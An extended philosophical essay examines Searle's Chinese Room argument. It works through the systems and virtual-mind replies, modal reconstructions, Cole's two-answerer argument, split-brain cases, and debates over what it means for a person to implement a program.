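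The Part-Of principle and the Incorrigibility Thesis conflict only if a part of someone can do what he sincerely denies being able to do. Braswell, in *Copeland on Searle*, offers a real case. A patient with a damaged primary visual cortex walked down a hallway strewn with trash cans, filing cabinets and other obstacles, and avoided them all without being aware of them. Braswell concludes that the patient's visual system understood where the obstacles were. This conclusion requires a very broad definition of understanding, as any use of acquired information to reach a goal, and Searle would say that a thermostat nearly meets it. The case does show that parts of people can do surprisingly clever things without their knowledge.

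### A principle about understanding only

Searle needs only a restricted form of the Part-Of principle, which says that if a person does not understand a language, no part of that person understands it. The theorem-proving cortex is a counterexample to this claim only if proving a theorem requires understanding it.

The narrower claim would follow if only whole persons could understand anything. Margaret Boden holds something like this view, since she thinks that people, not brains, understand English. Searle can't use it, though, because he sees nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English. Copeland quotes him comparing this with digestion, which a person does because his stomach does it. The comparison might help Searle, because if a whole understands whenever one of its parts does, then a whole that doesn't understand can't have a part that does.

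When a stomach digests food, we can say the person digests it because the stomach feeds the rest of the body. If a stomach received pizza through one tube and emptied through another, so that nothing reached the blood, it would still digest the pizza, but the man would starve. Copeland similarly concludes from his own examples that the Part-Of principle fails when a subsystem can do something and its results go straight to the outside world instead of to the rest of the person. He imagines researchers who get a man's liver to work like a brain, with its own inputs and outputs, and thinks such cases would refute the principle for every kind of cognition, including understanding.

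Searle could deny that a liver understands anything if it only runs a program, but not if it has also acquired the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain. He says that whatever has those powers can understand, so by his own standards the liver would understand Chinese while the man didn't. He might object that such an organ is no longer part of the man but a second creature inside him. A defender of the systems reply could then say the same of the Chinese-answering system, which would cast doubt on the premise that the system is part of the operator. Either way, the narrower claim needs further restriction.

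Causey tries to do without any such principle by applying the Chinese Room again at each level. If someone suggests that a subsystem of the man understands Chinese, Causey imagines that subsystem as another little man following rules, who for the same reason doesn't understand Chinese either. If someone then suggests that a subsystem of the little man understands, Causey repeats the argument, and so on until there are no further parts. But while the original man can tell us that he doesn't understand, we have no such report from the subsystems. To assume that they don't understand either is to assume what Causey set out to prove.

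Searle has a better basis for a restricted principle. He says that the Chinese subsystem, as he has described the case, is simply the part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols according to English rules. Unlike the liver, this subsystem consists of things the man consciously does, such as recalling a rule, comparing two shapes and writing down a third. So Searle could claim that a process made up entirely of a person's own conscious acts can't contain any understanding that the person lacks. This is much more plausible than the general principle, since it is hard to see where the extra understanding could come from.

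### The memorised chess program

Turing's chess program for a "paper machine" is a good test of this last claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests imagining someone who has never heard of chess and memorises the program. He receives strings such as "N-KB3", works through the rules in his head, and returns other strings. Someone outside moves the pieces on a board and may lose the game.

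Every step is one of the man's conscious acts. He adds five to three, which are the values of a rook and a knight. Later he compares two totals and discards the string with the lower one, which stands for a move that would have lost the queen. He could report each of these steps accurately, but not that a queen had been in danger. So a process made up of a person's conscious acts can have a purpose and a complicated structure that he knows nothing about. His ignorance of chess is therefore weak evidence about how well the process plays it.

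The man may have played chess and be wrong when he says that he doesn't play, which is awkward for the Incorrigibility Thesis. Or the system, which is part of him, may have played when he did not, which is awkward for the Part-Of principle. Searle could avoid both problems by saying that nobody played against the person at the board, because the strings were moves only to those who could read them. This is hard to accept for chess, where being a rook is only a matter of moving, capturing and being captured as the rules specify, so a process that handles all of that correctly seems to leave nothing out.

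A hamburger, however, is more than a position in a system of rules, so someone could agree that the memorised program plays chess and still deny that a memorised program for Chinese understands the word for hamburger. The chess example therefore defeats the general Part-Of principle more clearly than it defeats the restricted one. It shows that the operator's ignorance does not prove that the system fails to understand, but Searle can still argue on other grounds that symbols with no connection to the world mean nothing.

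### Who is begging the question?

Copeland agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question, and he calls his own objection the "logical reply" to distinguish the two. He argues only that Searle's conclusion does not follow from his premise, which can be so even if the conclusion is true. He does not claim that the system understands, and he thinks that SAM, Schank's program for restaurant stories, does not.

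Block similarly divides the systems reply into a negative component, the denial that the system must lack understanding because the man does, and a positive component, the claim that the system does understand. Damper doubts that Copeland's separate label is very useful, because many people who give the systems reply mean only that the system *could* understand. He may be right about what they mean, but the distinction still matters to the charge that the systems reply begs the question. That charge is fair against anyone who asserts that the system understands and cites only its program and its right answers, but not against someone who asks Searle for the missing premise.

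Searle did answer the demand for a premise, but not well. He says the example shows that someone can run the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, and understand nothing, and "hence" that the same is true of all the systems inside that person. But the inference from the person to the systems inside the person is exactly what is in dispute, so he can't use the example as independent evidence that the system fails to understand. Harnad, who regards internalisation as decisive, says that speculation about a further system inside Searle shows only that the argument "is not a proof", and Damper suspects that Searle's critics would happily agree.

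Searle claimed to have refuted strong AI, so he has to rule out understanding in the system. Someone who merely doubts the refutation doesn't have to show anything about the system. But someone who believes that the system understands Chinese needs reasons beyond the failure of Searle's inference from the operator to the system.

### The modal versions

Several philosophers have tried to make the argument more rigorous with modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In 2006 Damper presented it as a reductio in five steps, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A reductio assumes the view under attack and derives a contradiction from it. The general idea is easy to express. Let P be the program, □ mean "necessarily" and ◇ mean "possibly":

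> Strong AI: □ (whatever runs P understands Chinese)
>
> Searle: ◇ (something runs P and does not understand Chinese)

These can't both be true. But Searle's argument depends on whether the "something" that runs P in his example is the thing that strong AI credits with understanding, and the symbols don't specify this.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, gives a longer reconstruction. The first six premises describe the scenario, in which the occupant knows English but no Chinese, receives Chinese strings and English rules, and handles the strings as well as a fluent speaker. The seventh premise is that if all this is jointly possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. The eighth is that it is jointly possible, and the conclusion is that syntax is not sufficient. Shaffer divides the seventh premise into two claims. The first is that if the scenario is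 possible, the occupant lacks the mental states of a native speaker. The second, which Shaffer labels SM, is that if the occupant lacks those states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Shaffer attacks SM by describing a world where meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, as liquidity emerges from large numbers of molecules. That world differs from ours in at most this respect. The room's occupant there may understand nothing, because the syntax in the room is too simple, but a richer system would produce understanding. If such a world is possible, the occupant's failure does not show that syntax is never enough. Shaffer thinks this improves on the usual systems replies, which beg the question by asserting that the room or its occupant understands Chinese.

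This is weaker than it looks as a defence of strong AI. Searle lets his opponents choose the program, so they can choose one rich enough for meaning to emerge. The occupant then either understands Chinese, which contradicts the story, or doesn't, in which case something else must understand it and we are back to asking whether the system does. Also, if meaning arises from syntax only because of a special law in Shaffer's world, the same program might run without understanding in a world that lacks the law. Searle could accept that, since he denies only that the program is sufficient *by itself*.

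In *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, Nute (2011) replies that Shaffer misread the modal scope of a major premise. The scope of a word like "necessarily" is the part of the sentence it governs. For example, it is necessarily true that if someone is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it is false that if someone is a bachelor, he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married. Such a misreading can make a defensible premise look absurdly strong, and Nute concludes that Searle's argument doesn't contain the error Shaffer alleged.

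In *模态版中文屋论证研究*, a study of this exchange, Feng Shuyi (冯, 2020) agrees with Nute that Shaffer's reading is wrong, but argues that neither of them has given enough reason to think that the argument has a logical hole or that it lacks one. Feng also complains more generally that disputes of this kind get nowhere because they rely on premises about what is possible that nobody can justify. That seems fair in the case of Shaffer's possible world, since anyone who already thinks that syntax could never produce meaning will deny that there is such a world, and describing it in more detail won't change their mind.

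### What runs the program

The modal versions show how much depends on the verb "run". In the three-line version of Searle's argument, strong AI is the claim that any system that runs the program thereby comes to understand Chinese. The man who has memorised the program carries out every step without any equipment, so he runs it in the ordinary sense, but he doesn't understand Chinese. If that is the relevant sense, strong AI as stated is false, even if some other system does understand Chinese.

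Block takes Searle in the room to be a system that understands English and not Chinese but that *implements* a system that understands Chinese, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi explains. On this view, running the right program ensures that something understands, but not necessarily the thing that runs it. The operator's ignorance of Chinese is therefore not a counterexample, even after he has memorised everything. But this claim is more ambitious than the one Searle refuted, because its defenders have to say what else in the man's head understands Chinese.

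## Whether a second mind could exist in the same head

One answer, known as the virtual mind reply, is that following the rules brings a new mind into existence, which is neither the man nor the whole made up of the man and his rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested a version of it in the 1980 commentaries on Searle's article, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher of the University of Sussex. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese. The virtual mind reply is only that running the program could create such understanding, which would belong to a new person whose knowledge and character come from the program and its data.

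The word "virtual" comes from computing. The computer scientist Rapaport explains in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (1990) that a physical computer can carry out instructions only in its own machine language. Programmers usually write in a more convenient language and imagine a machine that runs it directly, and this imagined machine is a virtual machine. One virtual machine can run on another. Rapaport's group had an artificial agent called CASSIE, which was a program in a system called SNePS, which was itself a program in the language Lisp. CASSIE was the same agent whether it ran on the group's computer that ran Lisp directly or on another that needed Lisp translated into the language C and then into machine language.

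A more familiar example is a video game console, which can run both a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, though neither description is true of the console. This shows how a virtual person could differ from the machine that runs it, but it gives no reason to think that a virtual person could understand anything, since nobody supposes that characters in ordinary video games do.

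### The passenger

Minsky thought the man with the memorised program was an extreme case of something normal. In his view, every mind has parts that interpret, and often misinterpret, what other parts are doing. He therefore thought it a mistake to suppose that each mind contains a single believer. If one part of a mind merely did the housekeeping for another, he would expect each to have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales.

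Sloman and Croucher claimed that if Searle faithfully carried out all the right programs, mental processes would occur in him without his knowing what they were. They called the owner of these processes a "passenger". If the rules required Searle to use what he saw around him, the passenger could learn about Searle from his behaviour and from what other people said about him, without Searle ever noticing.

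However, they held that a process counts as understanding only if it can interact with beliefs, motives, perceptions and decisions in a suitable larger system, and they denied that any AI program of the time understood anything. Their reply therefore does not support the claims about Schank's restaurant program. It applies to a far richer program, which Searle's argument must also cover.

Sloman and Croucher compared the passenger to a case of multiple personality, and the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block later made the same comparison. It is imperfect because the personalities are usually described as taking turns with the body, whereas the operator and the passenger would be active at the same time, with the operator carrying out each step of the passenger's thinking. Psychiatrists also disagree about how literally to take talk of several persons in such patients. But the comparison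 still casts some doubt on Searle's inference, because if two people shared a head, one of them could be ignorant of Chinese while the other spoke it fluently.

Later writers mostly made this point more precise. John Haugeland argued in 2002 that Searle asks what it would be like to implement another mind consciously, and that we can infer nothing about that mind from the implementer's ignorance. David Chalmers, in 1996, compared the operator to a demon who merely keeps the causal process running. He thought there might be two mental systems in one physical space, because the organisation behind the Chinese answers is quite distinct from the organisation behind the operator's own experiences. This version is the most useful to a functionalist because it gives a reason for counting two minds, namely that they are organised separately even though both involve the same neurons.

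Tim Maudlin's support is interesting because he attacked the idea that running a program could be enough for conscious experience, using an imaginary computer made of water buckets in a 1989 paper. He nevertheless wrote that "Searle has done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. That seems right, although it does not show that a second mind exists.

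### One program, two people

Cole gave the most careful argument that if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person is not the operator. He began with the conversation, which Searle leaves vague. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people's visits to restaurants. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker in unrestricted conversation would also have to deal with questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Suppose the operator had toast, and the Chinese answer mentions rice porridge. The operator is not lying, since he has no idea what anyone asked him or what he replied. His memories, opinions and tastes don't influence the answers.

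He takes this further with a two-language argument, in which one large program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, but its two halves exchange no information. The Chinese and Korean answers describe different lives and opinions. If asked in either language whether the speaker knows the other, the program answers no. Let C be whoever gives the Chinese answers, K whoever gives the Korean ones, and S the operator. Rapaport sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows.

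1. C ≠ K.
2. C = S if and only if K = S.
3. So either S is both C and K, or S is neither.
4. S is not both, because then C and K would be the same person.
5. So S is neither, and in particular C ≠ S.

The argument is valid. Line 1 rests on C and K having incompatible memories and abilities, since one person can't both know Korean and not know it. Line 2 relies on symmetry, in that the operator does the same kind of work for both languages, so there is no reason to identify him with one answerer rather than the other. Cole added that a different operator could take over mid-conversation without changing who gave the Chinese answers.

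Rapaport agrees that the operator is not identical with C or K, but thinks identity is the wrong relation to ask about. The operator *implements* C and K, as a computer implements programs, and one thing can implement two others without making them the same. Cole can agree with this much, but Rapaport also argues that whatever a virtual machine does, the machines below it do too. On Rapaport's view, if C understands Chinese, so does the operator, even though he sincerely denies it.

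Rapaport gives the example of a student who follows a complicated procedure for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest whole number that divides both, which for 12 and 18 is 6). She is computing greatest common divisors even though she does not know what they are. Similarly, a person who presses calculator buttons as instructed may be adding without realising it, and may even deny it.

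This is persuasive about arithmetic but not about understanding. We say that the student computes greatest common divisors because her procedure yields the right numbers, whatever she thinks she is doing. Searle asked whether the man understands Chinese as he understands English, and the man can't translate a word of it or act on anything he reads. It is also hard to say which properties pass down from C and K to the operator. If they all do, he both knows Korean and doesn't know it, which is a contradiction. If only knowledge and beliefs pass down, he avoids the contradiction but acquires two extra life stories that he is unaware of and will never act on. It is more natural to say, as Cole does, that these belong to somebody else, if they belong to anybody. Rapaport himself ends by asking whether we should say only that adding is going on, without saying who adds.

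A bigger problem for Cole is that "C" may not name anyone who understands anything. A novelist can write two characters with incompatible memories, one who speaks only Chinese and one who speaks only Korean. By the reasoning in the five lines, the characters are distinct from each other and from the novelist, but neither of them understands a language. So the argument shows that there are two characters, but it would take a further argument to show that they have minds. Cole has not made a mistake, because his conclusion is conditional. Rapaport likewise notes that the argument allows for *at most* two minds and does not show that there are any.

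A defender of virtual minds can point out that the novelist uses her own understanding to work out what her characters would say, whereas the operator contributes none, so something else must account for the sensible answers to new questions. Searle would reply that the programmers' understanding accounts for them. Rapaport gives the example of an actor playing Hamlet, who does not really kill Polonius but does really talk to the other actor. Some simulated activities are real instances of the activity and others are not, and the two-language argument cannot establish which kind understanding is.

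### Whose knowledge is Searle describing?

Searle had already responded to something close to the virtual mind reply when he compared the man's English and Chinese subsystems. He wrote that the English subsystem knows what hamburgers are, knows that it is answering questions about restaurants, and draws inferences from the stories. In his account, the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another, and that symbols come in, are manipulated according to rules in English, and go out.

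This describes what the *operator* knows about the Chinese well, but it is a strange description of a second mind. If there were a Chinese speaker in the man's head, that speaker would not know the rules, or that they were in English, any more than English speakers know which neurons fire when they hear the word "hamburger". Asked in Chinese which rule produced his last answer, he would presumably say that he wasn't following any rule. Searle's wording makes it easier to confuse the operator with the second mind, because he switches from "the Chinese subsystem" to "he" in the middle of the comparison. He does the same with the English subsystem, but it is harmless there because that subsystem is more or less the man himself.

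Even if Searle has described the wrong thing, it does not follow that anything in the man's head knows about hamburgers. Searle might say that he was only accepting his opponents' view for the sake of argument, and that there is no second knower. His other rejoinder, that the Chinese subsystem is merely the symbol-handling part of the English one, suggests that he holds this view.

The Chinese answers depend on the man's English, since he could not follow the rules without it. But this kind of dependence is ordinary between layers of a computer. CASSIE depended on Lisp at every moment, which does not mean that its stored beliefs could be found in the definition of Lisp. Suppose the memorised data include a Chinese sentence saying that the speaker's mother lives in Harbin. That sentence affects what the Chinese answers say about holidays, trains and the cold, but it has no effect on the man's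 own plans, because to him it is a row of shapes. It belongs to the English subsystem in the sense that the man stores it and looks it up, but functionalists classify a stored item by what it does, and by that standard it belongs elsewhere.

Searle can still reasonably complain that nobody has independent grounds for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese. The Harbin example offers a different kind of ground, because it concerns how the stored sentences affect one another and not just whether the replies are good. But it will convince only those who already think the right pattern of effects is enough for understanding.

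### The operator as a witness

Searle begins his case that the example involves no understanding by saying it seems obvious to him that he would not understand a word of the Chinese. Larry Hauser says the argument has a Cartesian bias. Descartes thought that a mind knows its own contents better than it knows anything else. Hauser thinks Searle trusts this kind of inward certainty too much when he uses the operator's impression to decide whether understanding is present.

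The charge is only partly fair. Searle doesn't need the operator to be infallible about himself, since people who know no Chinese can usually tell that they don't. Even if nobody trusted introspection, the operator's behaviour would establish his ignorance well enough, because he can't translate a Chinese sentence into English, follow a Chinese recipe or laugh at a Chinese joke at the right moment.

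Hauser's charge has more force when the question is whether *someone else* in the man's head understands Chinese. Introspection tells a person only about his own states, so the man would feel that he didn't understand Chinese whether or not a second mind in his head did. His feeling is therefore no evidence either way. If testimony counts, there is also testimony on the other side, since anyone who asks in Chinese whether the speaker understands Chinese will be told yes. Searle would dismiss this answer because a program produced it, and perhaps he would be right to, for much the same reason that people distrust what language models say about their own experiences. But he would then be relying on his view of programs to decide which testimony to believe, so he couldn't use the man's report to support that view.

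### Two hemispheres

In some neurological patients, part of the brain seems to know something that the person sincerely denies knowing. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In the standard experiment, the patient stares at a dot while a picture flashes to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. A picture on the left then reaches only the right hemisphere. Patients typically say they saw nothing there, while the left hand picks out the matching object.

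Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient, P.S., in the 1970s. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His right hand chose a chicken from an array of cards, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The part of him that spoke had not seen the snow, and invented a reason without any sign of doubt.

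P.S. was unusual because his right hemisphere could also spell. The experimenters asked questions aloud but flashed the key word only to the right hemisphere, and he answered by arranging letter tiles with his left hand. Asked what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race". Answering the same question aloud, he said he wanted to be a draughtsman. This looks much like Cole's two answerers, but P.S. is only one patient, and both answers might come from a single person who wanted to do both jobs, as many teenagers might.

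Scientists and philosophers argued in the 1960s and 1970s about whether split-brain patients have two minds. Yair Pinto and colleagues reopened the question in 2017, when they tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. They confirmed that perception was divided, since the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But the patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could locate and identify it well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that consciousness remains unified even though perception is split. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied in 2018 that one hemisphere can pass hints to the other through the body, for example with a small movement that the other hemisphere notices. Such a hint could convey a yes or a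 no, or one of a few positions, without any shared experience.

A joint review in 2020, led by Edward de Haan and with authors from several sides of the dispute, found the evidence insufficient to decide between one consciousness and two, and raised the possibility that the answer lies somewhere in between. That caution seems justified, because few patients were available and their brains had often been abnormal for years before surgery.

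Even the more cautious reading weakens the idea that nothing in a person's head can understand what the person who speaks does not. P.S.'s right hemisphere responded sensibly to a snow scene, though nothing he said showed any awareness of it. But split-brain patients don't directly support strong AI. Both hemispheres are living brain tissue, so Searle could accept two minds in one skull without changing his claims about programs. The virtual mind reply also requires one mind to exist because another is following rules, and neither hemisphere of a split-brain patient produces the other in this way.

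### Looking for a virtual mind in the laboratory

In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply by experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his results were negative. His volunteers learned the arithmetic of a finite field, a small set of elements that can be added and multiplied by rules much like the ordinary ones. In a field of five numbers, for example, counting starts again at 0 after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters. The volunteers worked first from a table of rules and later from memory, so the design was a small version of internalisation.

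People who had not learned what the letters stood for mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters meant. Kaernbach compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a control group who did know. If the uninformed volunteers had some hidden grasp of the arithmetic, one might expect them to be slow and fast on the same problems as the informed ones. The two patterns correlated quite highly, but Kaernbach could explain this by how much the volunteers had to hold in memory and by response priming, in which an earlier event speeds up a response. He found no trace of hidden knowledge of what the letters meant.

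The experiment is ingenious, and it is good evidence that these volunteers did not secretly understand the task, but it is a weak test of the virtual mind reply. Nobody who gives the reply thinks that a handful of arithmetical rules would create a mind. Sloman and Croucher required a system with beliefs and motives, and Cole required a program that could hold any conversation. The reply also does not imply that a virtual mind's knowledge would affect the operator's reaction times. Its defenders hold that the virtual mind and the operator are separate, so a delay in the operator's responses would show how hard he found the rules. And a computationalist expects the operations, fully described, to account for all the timing, because on that view the understanding consists in those operations and does not act on them from outside.

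It is hard to see what result would have been evidence for a virtual mind. If the uninformed volunteers had shown a pattern that only knowledge of the numbers could explain, the obvious conclusion would have been that they had worked out what the letters meant. This is a fault in the experiment, but also a worry about the reply, because its defenders have not said what they would expect to observe if they were wrong.

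### Penrose, Harnad and the conscious neurons

In 2002 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined the symbol-handling spread over the population of India. He thought it very implausible that some disembodied understanding should attach to people carrying out an algorithm without affecting their own consciousness. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had told a similar story in 1961, in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium, each doing small sums on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero takes this to prove that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

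Cole had a good answer to this kind of intuition. He asked readers to imagine that each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of what it does, including receiving chemicals and releasing them onto its neighbours. The neurons would find it just as incredible that their activity added up to someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. Even if every neuron thought only in Chinese, it would not follow that Cole understood Chinese, or that he failed to understand English.

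Penrose's objection appeals to how unlikely the understanding seems to those who do the work, but Cole shows that it would seem equally unlikely to them even when it is real. That doesn't show that a stadium of students could understand Portuguese. Searle could say that Cole's neurons, conscious or not, still have the biological powers of neurons, and that students passing numbers do not. Penrose also has separate reasons, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for denying that computation can account for consciousness.

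Harnad objects on different grounds. He regards virtual minds as desperate metaphysics, invented to save a theory from an obvious counterexample, and in 1992 he defended Searle against two supporters of the idea, Patrick Hayes and Don Perlis. His diagnosis appears in *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors* (1990), a reply to the computer scientist Michael Dyer, whose *Intentionality and Computationalism* had argued that the foundations of AI survive both Searle's arguments and Harnad's own. The reply describes an illusion that people create when they project a meaning onto tea leaves or a dream and, when challenged, defend it by reading off more of the same meaning. The suspicion would be that we likewise read the Chinese answers as the words of a person, then cite what that "person" says as evidence that he exists.

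Cole's argument is open to this suspicion, since everything he tells us about C and K comes from reading their answers as sincere. Tea leaves are not quite a fair comparison, though, because they will bear almost any reading, and no reading of them predicts what the next cup will look like. If we read the Chinese answers as describing a woman from Harbin who dislikes the cold, we would expect certain replies to new questions, and the actual replies could prove that reading wrong. Harnad can respond that successful predictions show only how well the program's symbols suit readers who know Chinese. Chalmers's version of the reply is less vulnerable to this objection, because he counts minds by how the inner states cause one another, which they do whether or not anyone reads the output. But his version assumes that a man recalling rules and obeying them produces the same pattern of causes as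 a machine running the program.

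## Whether following the rules reproduces the right causal organisation

Functionalists ascribe understanding only to things with the right causal organisation, so they need to know whether a man who follows memorised rules has it. Searle assumed he does, because the man goes through every step of the program and gives the right answers. Some functionalists reply that he has not reproduced what goes on in a Chinese speaker. The opposite worry is that if running a program only means matching it step by step, a brick wall might run one too. Both objections depend on what it means for a physical thing to run a program.

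### What it takes to run a program

Philosophers use the word "implementation" for the relation between an abstract program and a physical thing that runs it. On the simplest account, a thing implements a program if its physical states correspond to the program's states and the two go through matching sequences. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, gave a stricter account, based on what he called a combinatorial-state automaton. The states of the drinks machine had no parts. A state of Chalmers's automaton is a list of components, each of which has one of a finite number of values, as each square of a chessboard is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. The rules give the next value of every component, and the output, for each combination of input and state:

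> ([I¹, …, Iᵏ], [S¹, …, Sⁿ]) → ([S′¹, …, S′ⁿ], [O¹, …, Oˡ])

A physical system implements the automaton if it has a separate part for each component, and the states of the parts correspond to the values of the components in such a way that all these transitions hold. Chalmers stipulates that the parts occupy different regions of space. He also requires the transitions to be reliable, which means that, as with the drinks machine, they must hold even for states and inputs that never occur.

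Suppose a device has two switches, each either up or down. When a signal arrives, the left switch moves to the position the right one was in. The right switch goes up if the two were in different positions, and down if they were in the same position. If the device starts with the left switch up and the right one down, successive signals take it to down–up, then up–up, then back to up–down, and the cycle repeats. The switches are never both down in this cycle, but the device implements the automaton only if a signal would have left them both down if they had been. A film of the switches would show the same sequence but would not implement the automaton.

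### The operator's memory and his obedience

Chalmers thinks the original room passes this test. The man's brain implements one automaton and the marks on the paper implement another, because each mark determines what the man writes next, and a different mark would have led him to write something else.

Once the man has memorised everything, the components are items in his memory. They probably don't occupy separate regions of his brain, since one neuron can help to store many memories, so he doesn't meet the definition if it is read literally. But Chalmers suspected that requiring separate regions was too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves stored values around and uses pointers to find them, and nobody thinks that it has stopped running its programs. He suggested that such a machine strictly implements a more complicated automaton, related in the right mathematical way to the simpler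 one. Some independence condition is still needed, because without one any system that matched the program's total states would automatically count as having all the components.

The main question seems to be whether the man could change one memorised item without disturbing the rest. Suppose he replaces the characters for Harbin, where the Chinese speaker's mother is supposed to live, with those for Dalian. If the answers about trains and the weather change accordingly and the others stay the same, the item affects the answers independently of the other items, wherever his brain stores it. A man who really had memorised the program could do this, though he would not know that the change concerned where someone lived.

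He must also be disposed to answer questions that nobody asks. A man who had memorised answers for only one conversation would fail this test, but Searle's operator has a rule for any input. A harder problem is that every transition depends on his understanding English and being willing to follow instructions. A computer's stored instruction sets switches that bring about the next state, whereas a remembered sentence does so only because the man understands it and still wants to cooperate. He might get bored and stop. This need not prevent him from having the right causal organisation, since Chalmers allows an exception for extraordinary circumstances, and a laptop with a flat battery doesn't carry out its program either. If Searle stipulates a perfectly obedient man, the transitions are reliable enough.

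A second example of Searle's fits the definition less well. He considered a program that copies the brain of a Chinese speaker synapse by synapse, and imagined a man opening and closing valves in a corresponding system of water pipes. Searle added that the man could do without the pipes and perform all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. But an imagined valve, unlike a real one, has no effect until the man remembers that it is shut and works out what follows. Real neurons also act at the same time, whereas he would have to go through billions of them in turn, and halfway through a round his memory would hold a mixture of old and new values.

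The man is therefore keeping a record of a network, which is not obviously the same as having one in his head. The record might still implement the network indirectly, as Chalmers suggested for virtual memory, if each entry reliably affected the others the way the synapses would. A functionalist who accepts this for a computer that simulates a network a few units at a time has no obvious reason to deny it for the man.

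### The go-between

Jerry Fodor came to deny that Searle in the room runs whatever program a Chinese speaker's brain runs. In 1980 he had agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. He thought that a computer would also need the right causal connections to the world, and that connections through a little man in its head were not the right ones. In an exchange with Searle published in 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he went further and held that a system runs a program only if its symbols are the *proximate* causes of their effects, with no person in between. By that standard Searle does not run the program, so his ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant to the claim that anything strongly equivalent to a Chinese speaker's brain would speak Chinese.

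Searle called Fodor's objection perhaps the most "desperate" of the many criticisms he had received. He took Fodor to be claiming, without argument, that the man's setting out to implement the program's steps is the very reason he does not implement them.

Searle is right that Fodor needs an argument. In a real computer, one symbol hardly ever directly causes the next, because wires, transistors and a clock signal come between them. When operators connected telephone calls, a call went through only because someone heard the number and plugged in a cord, but the caller still made the telephone ring. Turing also modelled his machines on a person working through a procedure by hand, so it would be strange if a person couldn't run a program. And functionalists say that it doesn't matter what fills a causal role, so an exception for people looks ad hoc, rather like Putnam's stipulation about swarms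 of bees.

Fodor may be right about a narrower point, that the man carries out the procedure in the wrong way. A payroll clerk and a payroll machine can carry out the same procedure, although the clerk gets from one step to the next by reading and paying attention. This difference matters only if understanding depends on how a brain gets from one step to the next, as well as on the procedure. But in that case the man would lack something that no program specifies, and a digital computer may lack it too.

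### Whether a person can run any program

Searle's argument works only if the man can run any program his opponents choose. In a 1990 *Scientific American* article, Searle wrote that "one hardware system can run an indefinite range of computer programs". Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, traces this assumption to the Church–Turing thesis, but argues that the thesis does not support it and that the assumption is false.

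According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function, meaning any pairing of inputs with outputs, that a step-by-step procedure can compute. Chalmers, for another purpose, describes two machines that compute the same function. One prints 0 whatever number it receives. The other works out at length whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. The machines run different programs, but the thesis is only about the function, which is the same for both. So even if the man can match the answers of any program, it does not follow that he can run it. Sprevak concludes that someone can accept Searle's argument and still hold that understanding consists in running a program.

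Filipović (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, replies that Sprevak can reach this conclusion only by giving up part of his criticism or by adding one of the usual replies to Searle. Interpreters also raise a practical difficulty. When a computer can't run a program directly, it can run an interpreter, another program that carries out the first one's instructions. Rapaport's CASSIE ran on layers of interpreters. If running an interpreter counts as running the interpreted program, the man can memorise an interpreter, and it is hard to see which programs he would still be unable to run. Sprevak could answer that interpreted programs don't run in the sense that matters for understanding, but this would exclude much ordinary software.

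Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, argue that the lesson of Searle's room cannot simply be extended to modern programs. The Church-Turing thesis covers computations whose input is complete at the start, like the jobs that early computers read from punched cards, and Searle's room, with its batches of symbols, works in much the same way. Modern programs take in new information as they run, and some, such as operating systems, never finish. Petters and Jung therefore conclude that we must examine each kind of program separately.

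They are right about the Church–Turing thesis, so Searle needs a better reason for his claim about all programs. But he may well have one. The man could look up when a new slip arrives, glance at a clock or toss a coin when a rule requires it, and they concede that the new information might mean no more to him than the old.

### How close the match has to be

Even if the man can run any program, the program he runs may not have the organisation of a Chinese speaker. Georges Rey, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, noted in 1986 that a system which only exchanges messages is not functionally equivalent to a person who also sees and acts. In 2002 he added that functionalists need not equate understanding a language with having a conversation manual. He instead sketched a "modest mind" that perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its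 goals and its representation of the world, and translates Chinese into and out of its own internal code.

SAM was clearly nothing like this. But Searle never required the program to be a manual. A program can specify inference, decision-making and translation into an internal code, so the man could memorise rules for all three. Only perception and action are clearly beyond him while he has only symbols to work with. Rey's point does give functionalists a reason to say that the man lacks a Chinese speaker's organisation, but by the same reasoning, so does a computer with only a keyboard and a screen.

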